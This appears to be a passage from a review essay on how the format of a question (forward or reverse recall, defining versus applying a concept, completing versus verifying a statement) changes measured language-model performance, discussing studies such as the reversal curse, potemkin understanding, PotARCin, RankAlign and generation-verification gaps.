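Both groups also tested the large commercial models of 2023. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named a parent 79% of the time. They then asked for the child of each parent in the resulting 1,573 pairs. GPT-4 answered only 33% correctly, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not her son. Training to protect privacy might have lowered GPT-4's score on the second question, but models without such training showed the same gap.

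Allen-Zhu and Li asked GPT-4 which of two people was born earlier, using people from Wikipedia whose birth dates it could almost always give correctly. When it answered without first writing the dates, it scored 71.1% for people born from 1900 to 1950 and 52.3%, no better than guessing, for people born from 1900 to 1910. They suggest that the second score was lower because those people appeared less often in the training text. But their birth dates are also closer together, so a rough idea of when someone was born helps less. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 could supply the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8%. With the Bible, it could find the previous verse by writing the verse number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number, because verse numbers appear both before and after the text.

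In May 2024 Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 still failed on a handful of examples of classification, comparison and inverse search. These examples don't establish a failure rate, and both models are now old.

More recent models do much better on facts from Wikipedia. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts. They first checked whether a model could supply each fact when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. They then asked about it without the passage, both in the original order (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). Of the facts GPT-5 could supply with the passage, it recalled 82.9% when asked in the original order and 74% in reverse. Written reasoning improved its recall in both directions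 and narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2.

In the strongest models, 95–98% of the facts passed the first check. Without reasoning, these models failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts, and with reasoning they failed to recall 11–12%. The standard was strict, since a model had to answer four versions of the question, two in each direction, and get each right more than half the time. Even so, a tester who asked each question once, without the passage or written reasoning, would have counted as missing many facts that the models had stored.

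The small gap between directions doesn't prove that newer models can reverse a fact they have read in only one order. Well-known facts appear on the internet in many forms, and Berglund and colleagues had warned that this could hide the problem. Calderon and colleagues found that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple choice, and took this as evidence that the models had learned the connection in both directions. But Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the models may instead be recalling forwards from each option. Calderon and colleagues also didn't ask the models to sort people by birth month or compare two people, so their results don't show whether the models still need to write the attribute down for such questions.

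*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) reports a more controlled test using invented facts, including facts about categories. The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on made-up categories related in ways like dogs and mammals, then trained it to reason in writing by rewarding correct answers. With reasoning, the model could combine two facts, such as "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded", about as well as when it had all the text in its prompt. This is the closest recent parallel to going from Anya to October and from October to "even". The improvement carried over to a second set of categories on which the model had not practised reasoning.

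Pure reversals were still difficult. On Berglund and colleagues' fictitious celebrities, the model failed without written reasoning, even with 16 attempts. With reasoning, it sometimes succeeded by guessing and checking. Asked to name the free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken, for example, it recalled one celebrity after another and what each was famous for, rejecting an architect, a hoverboard racer and an astronaut. Chaudhry and colleagues found that these checks often went wrong, and the model's accuracy stayed well below its accuracy when the facts were in the prompt.

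Guessing and checking was feasible partly because there were only 120 names and the experimenters had trained the model to produce them at random. It would not be feasible with Allen-Zhu and Li's 100,000 people. With two categories it would be easy, as long as the model has the two names to try. If someone gave Ines a card with "A" and "B" written on it, she could sort mushrooms as well as Omar by recalling what each kind looks like and picking the better match.

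## Models that define a concept correctly and then misapply it

A concept such as the haiku is a set of rules that someone can state, use to recognise a poem, or follow when writing one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that can state such rules can also use them. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it had to supply the last word of the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out", it wrote "soft". When asked separately, it recognised that the two words don't rhyme.

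Mancoridis and colleagues call this kind of failure a *potemkin*, after the Potemkin villages, which were only façades. A tester who asked GPT-4o only for the definition would have overestimated its ability to use rhymes.

### Why a few questions are enough for people

Teachers can't test a student on every possible poem, so they ask a few questions and infer the rest. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of consistent ways. A student who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake every time, so one well-chosen question will reveal it.

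They define an *interpretation* of a concept as a function f that maps each piece of text to 1 if it is a valid use of the concept under that interpretation, and to 0 otherwise. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of all interpretations that people might hold. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions S such that any f in F_h that agrees with f\* on every question in S must be f\*. A person who answers every question in a keystone correctly must therefore have the correct interpretation.

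Suppose people held only three views of what a haiku is: three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (the correct view), three lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, or any three short lines. A teacher could ask whether a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables is a haiku. Only people with the correct view would say no, so this one question is a keystone.

A model has its own set of possible interpretations, F_l. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that a keystone is a valid test for models if F_l = F_h, which means that models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the test would still work for a model that lacked some human misconceptions. The keystone fails only if the model can hold a wrong interpretation that still gives the right answer to every keystone question. For example, a model might count syllables correctly except in poems about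 snow, which it always accepts. It would pass the teacher's test if the poem was about something else, and no teacher would think to check for snow because no student makes that mistake.

Many benchmarks reuse exams written for people. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that if models have potemkins, a good score on such an exam does not establish that a model understands the subject. They accept a narrower inference, that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on other questions from the same source.

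But the framework treats understanding as all or nothing. A single wrong answer makes f differ from f\*, and by that standard hardly anyone understands multiplication, because everyone sometimes makes mistakes. Finding some potemkins in a model is therefore unsurprising. The argument against exams holds only if potemkins are much more common in models than in people who gave equally good definitions.

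### Seven models and 32 concepts

To measure how often models define a concept correctly and then misapply it, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases. The researchers asked seven models to define each concept, graded the 224 definitions themselves, and judged 94.2% of them correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers looked at its answers about that concept in three other formats.

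In the classification task, the model had to label each example as a true or false instance of the concept. Each literary and game theory concept had five true and five false examples. The researchers wrote some of the literary examples and took others from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended. Doctoral students in economics wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists decided by majority whether each post showed a given bias.

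In the generation task, the model had to produce an example that met extra conditions, such as an analogy about friendship that used dialogue and included the word "gravity", or a situation that showed two biases but not a third. In the editing task, it had to change an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance of the concept, such as by filling a gap in a haiku. The researchers graded the literary answers, computer programs graded the game theory answers, and psychologists graded the answers about biases.

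The *potemkin rate*, measured separately for each task format, is the share of questions a model gets wrong when asked to use a concept it has defined correctly, rescaled for chance. The overall rate was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing.

These three numbers are easy to misread because Mancoridis and colleagues rescaled only the first. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, so they doubled the error rate for classification, which is the same as subtracting the chance-corrected score from 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that models answered 27.5% of the questions wrong. Guessing doesn't help with tasks like writing a sonnet, so they left the other two rates alone, and 0.40 there means that 40% of the answers were wrong. Classification therefore had the smallest share of wrong answers but the highest error rate after correcting for guessing. Another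 version of the paper gives 0.44 as the overall classification rate, but this can't be the average of the seven models, since none of them has a rate below 0.47 in the same table.

The overall rates also hide large differences between subjects. The first three rows below are averages of the seven models' rates.

| | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
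| Game theory | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Psychological biases | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Overall, as published | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Models did far worse at generation than at the other formats in game theory, but far better at it in biases. The overall editing rate mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 graded edits. Some single-model rates rest on very few answers because each model generated only one example per concept. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash has a generation rate of 1.00 in game theory because it got all nine examples wrong.

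One reason for the differences is that the formats had different requirements. To show that it could use Pareto optimality (an outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off), a model had to build a table of payoffs with a specified number of such outcomes and no repeated numbers. A model that understood the concept perfectly could still fail by using the same number twice. In Hu and Frank's terms, these extra conditions are task demands, and they were probably much greater in game theory than in a short story about someone's sunk costs.

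### Models that judge their own examples

A model that misuses a concept might have a wrong but stable idea of it, like the student who believes a haiku follows a 5-8-5 syllable pattern, or it might have no stable idea at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models, the original seven plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, to write five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its own examples one at a time and asked whether each was an instance of the concept. They again doubled the rate at which the model's answers disagreed with its original labels, so 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means the answers were no more consistent than random ones.

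Scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini, which contradicted itself on 1.5% of its examples, to 0.64 for GPT-4o, which did so on 32%. The average was 0.22. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61 overall and 1.04 in game theory, slightly worse than chance.

Mancoridis and colleagues take the results as evidence that models hold conflicting ideas of the same concept. That fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 well, but the other seven models' inconsistency scores average only 0.11. Qwen2-VL had the highest potemkin rate in classification and generation and tied for the highest in editing, but its inconsistency score was just 0.13. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, got about half of its edits wrong but scored 0.04 for inconsistency. These models may have consistently misunderstood the concepts, or disagreed with the graders about what counts as an instance. The test can't distinguish the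 two, because it never checks a model's examples against anyone else's judgement.

A second automated test extended the idea to other subjects. The researchers gave each model questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Whenever a model answered one correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them and grade its own answers. It also had to write a version of each answer with a subtle error and grade that too. In the published example, Claude correctly identified second cousins and then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but then marked that answer wrong.

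The average potemkin rate on this test was 0.62, or 31% before doubling. Mancoridis and colleagues call it a lower bound because a model that rejects its own answer must have got either the answer or the grade wrong, while a model that approves its own wrong answer goes undetected. The rate is a lower bound on errors of any kind, but it is a lower bound on misunderstanding only if every error counts as a misunderstanding. Models had many chances to make other errors, since they had to notice small mistakes planted on purpose and reject any answer whose reasoning was not completely correct, even if its conclusion was right.

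The two automated tests also produced very different results for the same models. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o contradicted themselves most often about their own examples but had two of the three lowest rates on the exam questions. o3-mini scored 0.03 on its own examples and 0.66 on the exam questions. These differences are large for such similar tests, since both compare what a model produces with how it judges the result.

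### Recited definitions and missing human scores

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, disputes the premise that people who can define a concept can also apply it. Students can memorise a definition and pass an exam without being able to apply it, and plenty of people can give examples of a concept they couldn't define. If so, a correct definition isn't reliable evidence of understanding even in people, and a model that defines a concept and then misapplies it is making a mistake that students also make.

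Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They simulated larger keystones by requiring a model to both define a concept and classify several examples correctly, then measured how well it did on ten more examples. Stricter keystones improved the results only modestly. This answers the complaint that one definition is too little evidence, at least for classification, but it doesn't establish how people would have done.

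Separate evidence suggests that models recall definitions without checking what they say. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) gave models definitions of technical terms that had been altered to make them false. All the models missed the error in 69 of them. Both reasoning models accepted another 78 that at least one of the other models rejected. One altered definition described a standby component that takes over after a failure, but left out that the failure has to be in the primary component. Sometimes a model identified the error in its written reasoning and accepted the definition anyway, apparently because it closely resembled the familiar one. These counts cover the most difficult cases, so they don't give a general error rate, but they are a reason to treat a correct definition as weak evidence of understanding.

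The lack of human scores is the more serious weakness. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the tasks were not too hard for people, and they give examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. Rhyming "out" with "soft" is a convincing example. But they selected these examples to illustrate the point, and many people would fail some of the other tasks. A Shakespearean sonnet has fourteen lines of iambic pentameter with a fixed rhyme scheme. Most people who can recite that definition would struggle to write one, let alone one that also had to meet three unrelated conditions. The guess in the LessWrong post that people would make fewer errors than the models did is plausible, but nobody knows how large the difference would be.

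The post also suggests that the doubling was meant to make the numbers look bigger. Doubling is a fair way to compare a two-way choice with an open task, as long as readers also see the raw error. The post's correction for the doubling mistakenly halved the generation and editing rates too, so it reported error rates of 20% for formats in which the models had failed 40% of the time.

It is also unclear how many of the classification errors were real. Whether a Reddit post shows "naive cynicism" is a matter of judgement, and a majority of three psychologists can be wrong. Models did worst at classifying the biases, where the labels are most open to dispute, and best in game theory, where the answers can be calculated. DeepSeek-R1's potemkin rate, for example, was 0.82 on the biases and 0.18 in game theory. Claude 3.5 wrote examples of every bias that satisfied the psychologists, and its potemkin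 rate was 0.00 for both generation and editing, but the rate rose to 0.62 when it had to find the same biases in Reddit posts. Recognising a bias in a rambling post may be harder than inventing a clear case of one, but disputed labels would produce the same pattern.

The reverse failure, using a concept correctly without being able to define it, hardly appears in these data. The researchers counted only concepts that a model had defined correctly, and the models gave just 13 wrong definitions. The experiment therefore measures how much a definition test overstates what models can do, but provides almost no evidence about the abilities such a test misses.

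### Puzzle rules in place of named concepts

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the same design to five models from early 2026. It avoided some of the problems above by replacing named concepts with the rules of abstract puzzles. The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a well-known test of reasoning. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Normally the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to one new grid.

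Beger and colleagues added five more formats for each of 400 puzzles:

- Definition: write a computer program that carries out the rule.
- Classification: look at five new pairs of grids and say which of them follow the rule, with all five answers correct.
- Generation: invent a new pair that follows the rule.
- Editing: repair a pair that breaks the rule without changing it too much.
- Inversion: given only the second grid of a pair, find a first grid that would produce it.

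A model can't recite a definition here, because the rule has no name and the program has to work on hundreds of grids. Software did all the grading, so no one had to judge whether an answer was good enough. The table shows the percentage of puzzles each model passed, averaged over two runs.

| | Normal test | Definition | Classification | Generation | Editing | Inversion | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
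| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 83.8 | 77.2 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 46.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 88.0 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 58.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 66.8 | 71.5 | 78.9 | 88.2 | 91.0 | 37.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 64.5 | 63.5 | 71.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 38.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 56.6 | 42.4 | 64.6 | 68.6 | 76.6 | 20.6 |

The share of puzzles that a model passed in all five formats was 25 to 52 percentage points below its normal score. Much of this drop comes from requiring a pass in every format. A model that passed each format 80% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 33% of the time. The models did better than this kind of calculation predicts (it gives 34.0% for GPT-5.4), because a puzzle that is easy in one format tends to be easy in the others.

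The differences are smaller when each format is scored separately. Most of GPT-5.4's scores, for example, are close to its score on the normal test. Models usually did worst on definition and classification, but these formats were also graded most strictly, since one wrong grid fails a program and one wrong judgement out of five fails a classification. Ranking the models by the normal test alone would most clearly have underrated Kimi K2.5, which came last on that test but did at least as well in each of the other five formats. Its share of puzzles passed in all five was nearly double MiniMax's and matched Claude's.

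Some of the failures have little to do with format, because models can also fail when asked again in the same format. In two runs, GPT-5.4 passed all five formats on 185 and 188 puzzles, but only 146 puzzles were in both sets. Beger and colleagues looked for hidden failures on 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had passed in every format. Asking once in each of the five formats exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for asking five times in a single format. They therefore recommend spreading a testing budget over several formats, but the advantage is small and almost disappears (15.0% against 14.4%) when they leave out generation.

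They also checked whether models contradict their own definitions. When a model wrote a program that solved the original puzzle but then answered wrongly in another format, the program agreed with that answer only 21.1% of the time. Low agreement is to be expected, because a fully correct program always disagrees with a wrong answer. The two agreed when the program fitted the original examples but encoded a slightly different rule, which the model also followed in its answer.

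A better comparison with the earlier study is how often models made any error after writing a working program. Based on Beger and colleagues' counts, the models got 7% of single classification judgements, 16% of generated pairs and 10% of inversions wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues found raw error rates of 27.5% for classification and 40% for generation. The materials are too different for these figures to measure progress, but the newer models were clearly much more reliable on these rules than the older ones were on sonnets and biases.

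Some of that reliability may come from familiarity, since the 400 puzzles are public and at least one of the models had trained on them. Beger and colleagues made 50 new puzzles to check. Normal scores fell to between 17% and 64%, and models solved only 1% to 8% of the puzzles in all five formats. After writing a working program for a new puzzle, models got 19% of classification judgements, 40% of generated pairs and 30% of inversions wrong. These figures come from only 128 working programs, nearly half of them Claude's.

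Classification scores on the new puzzles also depended heavily on which wrong examples the tester chose. GPT-5.4 rejected almost every false pair that a computer had made by altering or mismatching grids, but it accepted 47% of the false pairs that contained a person's mistake. The other models accepted 60% to 71% of those. Some of these pairs may actually be valid, since a few examples can fit more than one rule, and a pair that breaks the intended rule may follow another.

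Human scores are missing here too. Two or three testers usually tried each new puzzle, and Beger and colleagues kept it if at least one could solve it, but these testers, who were also colleagues, took only the normal test. The study also gave most models little time to reason, which matters because Claude's share of puzzles passed in all five formats fell from 37.6% to 21.8% without written reasoning.

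The puzzle study also differed from the original experiment by starting each format in a new conversation with only the example grids, so the model had to work out the rule again each time. In the original experiment, a model that defines a haiku and later judges one is told both times that the subject is haikus. When a model in the puzzle study wrote a correct program and then misjudged a pair, it may have misapplied the rule or settled on a different one the second time. Giving it the correct rule in words before each task would distinguish these explanations. If the errors remained, the model would have trouble using a rule it had been given.

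## Completing a statement versus judging whether it is true

Much of what people know about a category is usually true but has exceptions. For example, airplanes are fast, but an airplane with a broken engine isn't. A tester can check whether a language model has this kind of knowledge by having it complete "Airplanes are ..." or by having it answer yes or no to "Are airplanes fast?"

### Completing "Airplanes are ..."

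Before it writes a word, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. A tester can therefore measure how likely a model was to write "fast" even if it would have written something else. *LECAT* measures attribute prediction in this way:

score = log(probability of the target word) − log(probability of the likeliest word)

The score is 0 if "fast" is the most likely word, and negative otherwise. If the model gives "fast" a probability of 5% and the most likely word 20%, the score is log(0.05/0.20), or about −1.4.

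The researchers then added words to the sentence and compared the scores. Adding a colour ("Red airplanes are ...") should make no difference. Mentioning strong engines should make "fast" more likely, mentioning broken engines should make it less likely, and "Slow airplanes are ..." should make it least likely. A model passes a comparison if its two scores are in the right order, so guessing passes about half the time.

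They tested 199 pairs of a category and an attribute, such as lemons and yellow. About half came from studies of people, and the rest used attributes that the models often produced. The models were ten sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The training text for both families is public.

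The pass rate rose from 71.4% for the smallest Pythia model to 95.5% for two of the larger ones when the added words were irrelevant. The pass rate fell from 81.9% for the smallest model to about 50% for the largest ones when the added words should have strengthened the attribute.

These opposite trends may have the same cause. A model passes the irrelevant comparison if "fast" scores at least about as high after "Airplanes are" as after "Red airplanes are", so it passes even if "red" sharply lowers the score. A model that scores "fast" higher in the short, familiar sentence would do well on this comparison and badly on the one with strong engines. The researchers likewise suggest that larger models memorise the basic statement more strongly. The rise to 95.5% is therefore poor evidence that larger models know colour doesn't matter.

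Models of every size had trouble with contexts that should weaken the attribute. They scored "fast" higher for red airplanes than for airplanes with broken engines only 45% to 58% of the time. They scored it higher for airplanes with broken engines than for "slow airplanes" only 10% to 24% of the time, far below chance. Opposites often appear close together in text, so the word "slow" may make "fast" more likely. If so, the models failed this comparison because of word association, regardless of what they knew about airplanes.

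The researchers also trained a small model on children's stories with two invented categories added, such as "pezzdens", which are fast. When the added text only stated the attributes, the model passed the irrelevant comparison 90% of the time and the strengthening one 3% of the time. When the added text included sentences about when the attributes do and don't hold, the rates were 35% and 62%. The exact figures mean little with only two categories, but as with the invented biographies, the wording of the training text affected which questions the model could answer.

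To check that the probabilities matched what models actually write, *LECAT* had models continue prompts such as "Red airplanes are known for being". Another model judged whether each continuation implied the attribute. These judgements correlated with the scores at 0.88, so the two ways of measuring completion largely agree. But both start from the category and look for the attribute. *LECAT* never describes something and asks what it is, so it doesn't test classification.

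### Naming a category and checking one

*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested classification by having the model complete sentences such as "A poodle is a kind of ..." and answer questions such as "Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?" Both formats go from the item to its category, so the direction of the question can't explain a difference in results.

Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, answered yes when asked whether poodles are mammals, but it was not very likely to complete a sentence about poodles with "mammal". This example came 554th when the researchers ranked all their examples by the probability of the completion. "Fruit" was the model's most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of", but it answered no when asked whether olives are fruit.

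Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether the two formats agree about which answers are more and less certain, which a count of such contradictions would not show. For completion, they converted the probability p of each answer into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50%. For checking, they took the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no". They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 when the scores rise and fall together and 0 when they are unrelated.

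| Gemma-2-2B | All answers | Correct answers only | Incorrect answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Synonyms in context | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Trivia questions | not tested | 0.19 | not tested |
| Last word of a passage | not tested | 0.06 | not tested |

The correlation for all answers is higher partly because a model that can distinguish correct from incorrect answers in both formats will give the correct ones higher scores in both. Among correct answers alone, the certainty rankings from the two formats were much less similar.

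The correlation can be low even when the model gives few wrong answers. On categories, its yes-or-no scores ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 97.0% of the time. In the poodle example, the low probability of "mammal" doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, because "dog" is also correct and more natural. A tester who accepted only "mammal" would mark "dog" wrong.

Rodriguez and colleagues then trained models to rank answers in the yes-or-no format as they ranked them in completion. Across models and tasks, this raised the correlation between formats by about 0.32 on average. For Gemma's categories it rose from 0.76 to 0.94, while the 97.0% fell only to 93.5%. But agreement between formats does not guarantee that either is right. For trivia, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.57, but the model became much less accurate. The share of correct answers it accepted fell from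 63.7% to 39.8%, and the share it placed among its 100 most likely continuations fell from 88.6% to 44.5%.

### Correct answers that a model seldom writes

A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), explains why the two sets of scores shouldn't match exactly. It notes that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" name the same thing. A good checker should accept both, but a model answering a question will usually write the common one. Similarly, someone asked to name a noble gas is much more likely to say helium than oganesson, even if she knows both are correct.

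They derive a correction by imagining an agent that is unsure which answers are right, but never gives an answer it believes is wrong unless asked for a wrong one, and never gives an answer it believes is right when asked for a wrong one. Let V be the probability it assigns to a particular answer being right. Let a be how often, on average, it picks that answer when asked for a right one and believing it right. Let b be how often it picks the answer when asked for a wrong one and believing it wrong. The agent then produces the answer with probability G = V × a when asked for a right answer, and W = (1 − V) × b when asked for a wrong one. Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives

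V / (1 − V) = (G / W) × (b / a)

If the answer comes to mind equally easily in both situations, a and b are equal and cancel out. The score to compare with the yes-or-no answer is then log G − log W, and a word no longer gets a high score just for being common.

The researchers tried this correction on Gemma-2-9B, using sentences such as "An example of a bird is a ..." for ten categories. It raised the correlation between completing and checking from 0.32 to 0.48, and a real member of the category outscored a false one 81.2% of the time, up from 66.9%. The model had not changed, so part of the apparent gap came from how common the words were.

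The correction is imperfect because nobody can directly check whether a equals b in a real model. A version that needs less computation, which subtracts the log-probability of the answer without any question, worked about as well on categories. On programming problems with a larger Gemma model, this version lowered the correlation from 0.34 to 0.22, although it made correct programs outscore incorrect ones more often.

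The researchers also trained models to make their corrected completion scores follow their yes-or-no scores. On programming, the correlation between the two reached 0.76, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method, and the models checked answers as well as before or better. But the researchers chose tasks on which models were already better at checking answers than at producing them, so these results can't show which skill is usually stronger. They also measured how models ranked a fixed set of answers, so it remains unclear whether the models would write better answers.

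### Recognising a fact before recalling it

The *generation-verification gap* is the difference between how well a model produces answers and how well it judges proposed ones. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tracked this gap as models learned, forgot and updated invented facts. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari.

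The researchers trained eight open models, two each from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families, on 150 such facts. Each fact appeared in ten differently worded sentences, and the training included no questions. They then asked each model to name the cure, to accept the right cure when someone proposed it, and to reject a wrong one.

All eight models learned to judge whether statements of the facts were true before they could produce the facts themselves. At some points in training, a model judged statements well above chance while producing almost no correct answers. More training usually closed this gap, though it persisted throughout for the smallest Phi-4 model. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the old facts collapsed, while the ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. A test that used only open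 questions would have missed facts that the models had partly learned or partly forgotten.

After training on sentences that updated a fact, the models produced the new answer and stopped producing the old one. But when asked whether each answer was right, they accepted both. A tester who asked only about the new answer would have wrongly concluded that the update had fully succeeded.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, using stock index prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models tended to do well in both formats on facts that many websites mention, and badly in both on the most obscure ones. The gap between the formats was largest for facts between these extremes. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted it as true 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one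 88% of the time.

Checking accuracy averages 84% (from 80% and 88%), compared with 50% for producing. After correcting for chance, the scores are 0.68 for checking and about 0.50 for producing, so the gap shrinks from 34 points to 18.

Recognising an answer also takes less knowledge than recalling it. A model that remembers only that the home team won by a lot can reject many wrong scores. How useful this is for finding the answer depends on the number of candidates. With two candidates, a model with the figures above could usually identify the right one. With a thousand, a model that accepts 12% of false answers would accept about 120 of them, making the right answer hard to find.

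Asking the models to reason longer barely changed how often they produced the right answer, but it made the GPT-5.4 models more likely to accept proposed answers, right or wrong. Calderon and colleagues had found that reasoning helps models recall facts from Wikipedia, but an exact score or price may give a model little to reason from. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest version, refused most of the open questions about less familiar facts but still answered the yes-or-no questions about them. A tester who used only one format would therefore misjudge which questions the model will answer.

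On hard problems, the gap also arises because a solution can be easier to check than to find. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave several models 500 open questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, and had the models judge each other's answers. From OpenAI's o3-mini to o4-mini to o3, accuracy at judging rose faster than accuracy at answering. Raw accuracy can overstate how well a model judges here, since most answers to such questions are wrong and a model that rejected everything would usually be right. Some of the rise could therefore come from stronger models rejecting more answers.

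Models aren't always better at checking answers than at producing them. Hu and Frank cite work by West and colleagues in which models were generally better at producing, and suggest that the wrong options in those tests were deliberately hard to tell from the right ones. Mancoridis and colleagues also found that models rejected their own correct examples. When Davidson and colleagues asked models about weekly music charts, the models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. A tester can therefore widen, narrow or reverse the gap between checking and producing by choosing different wrong answers.

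### Which format is harder for a model

In 2024, Hu and Frank tested whether task demands affect weaker models more. They used 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On two reasoning tasks, they compared having the model write an answer with having it choose between fixed answers. On two language tasks, they compared asking the model a question with measuring its probabilities directly. For example, they either asked the model which word was most likely to come next or measured the probability it gave to the right word.

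Models generally did better in the less demanding format, and on three of the four tasks this advantage was significantly smaller for larger models. In the Pythia family, the advantage hardly changed with model size, at least on the tasks scored by accuracy. Hu and Frank also followed one model through its training and found that its abilities showed up earlier in the less demanding format.

The exception among the tasks was a set of trick questions. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but many people are tempted to say $3. In the fixed-choice version, a model passed if it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the tempting one. Small models gave the correct answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, but they gave other answers a much higher probability than either. The fixed-choice version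 therefore overstated their ability, because they passed on questions for which they would not have written the correct answer.

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested whether newer models still have trouble when asked directly for a judgment, using sentences that differ in emphasis. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good reply, while "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics. He tested 17 models, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters, in three formats. He compared the probabilities of the two sentences, asked which was better, and asked about each sentence separately whether it was acceptable.

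Every model did better than chance when measured by probabilities. Small models did significantly worse when asked which sentence was better, as Hu and Frank would predict, and larger models did better. But for three of the larger Gemma 4 models, asking gave clearly higher accuracy than measuring probabilities. Testing them only by probabilities, supposedly the less demanding format, would have underestimated what they knew.

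Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely emphasise words without being prompted, so any sentence with emphasis gets a low probability, which makes the difference between a good and a bad one harder to detect. When both sentences are in the question, the model only has to compare them. To test this, Pasternak replaced the usual marks around the emphasised word with random symbols, which models would be even less likely to write. Accuracy generally fell, but proportionally more for probabilities than for the choice between two sentences. The choice did significantly better in more than twice as many cases as with the usual marks.

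Task demands still affect larger models, though not always in the same format as smaller ones. Small models struggle with the question itself, while some larger ones handle the question well but do worse when the test depends on writing something unusual. The fairest format for one generation of models may therefore not be the fairest for the next.

### Classification and attribute prediction under Bayes' rule

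If a model had one coherent set of beliefs about a category, its answers to classification and attribute questions would be linked by Bayes' rule:

P(category | attribute) = P(attribute | category) × P(category) / P(attribute)

Here P(category | attribute) is the probability that something with the attribute belongs to the category. In the mushroom example, 90% of kind A and 10% of kind B have red caps, and the kinds are equally common, so half of all mushrooms have red caps. The probability that a red-capped mushroom is an A is 0.90 × 0.50 / 0.50, or 90%. If only one mushroom in ten were an A, 18% of all mushrooms would have red caps, and the probability would be 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.18, or 50%. It would then be true that 90% of As have red caps and that only half of red-capped mushrooms are As, so different answers to the two questions can both be correct.

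Ines's answers, however, are inconsistent. She knows how common red caps are in each kind and that the kinds are equally common, but when shown a red cap she can only guess. A tester who asked for her probabilities could spot the conflict without knowing anything about mushrooms.

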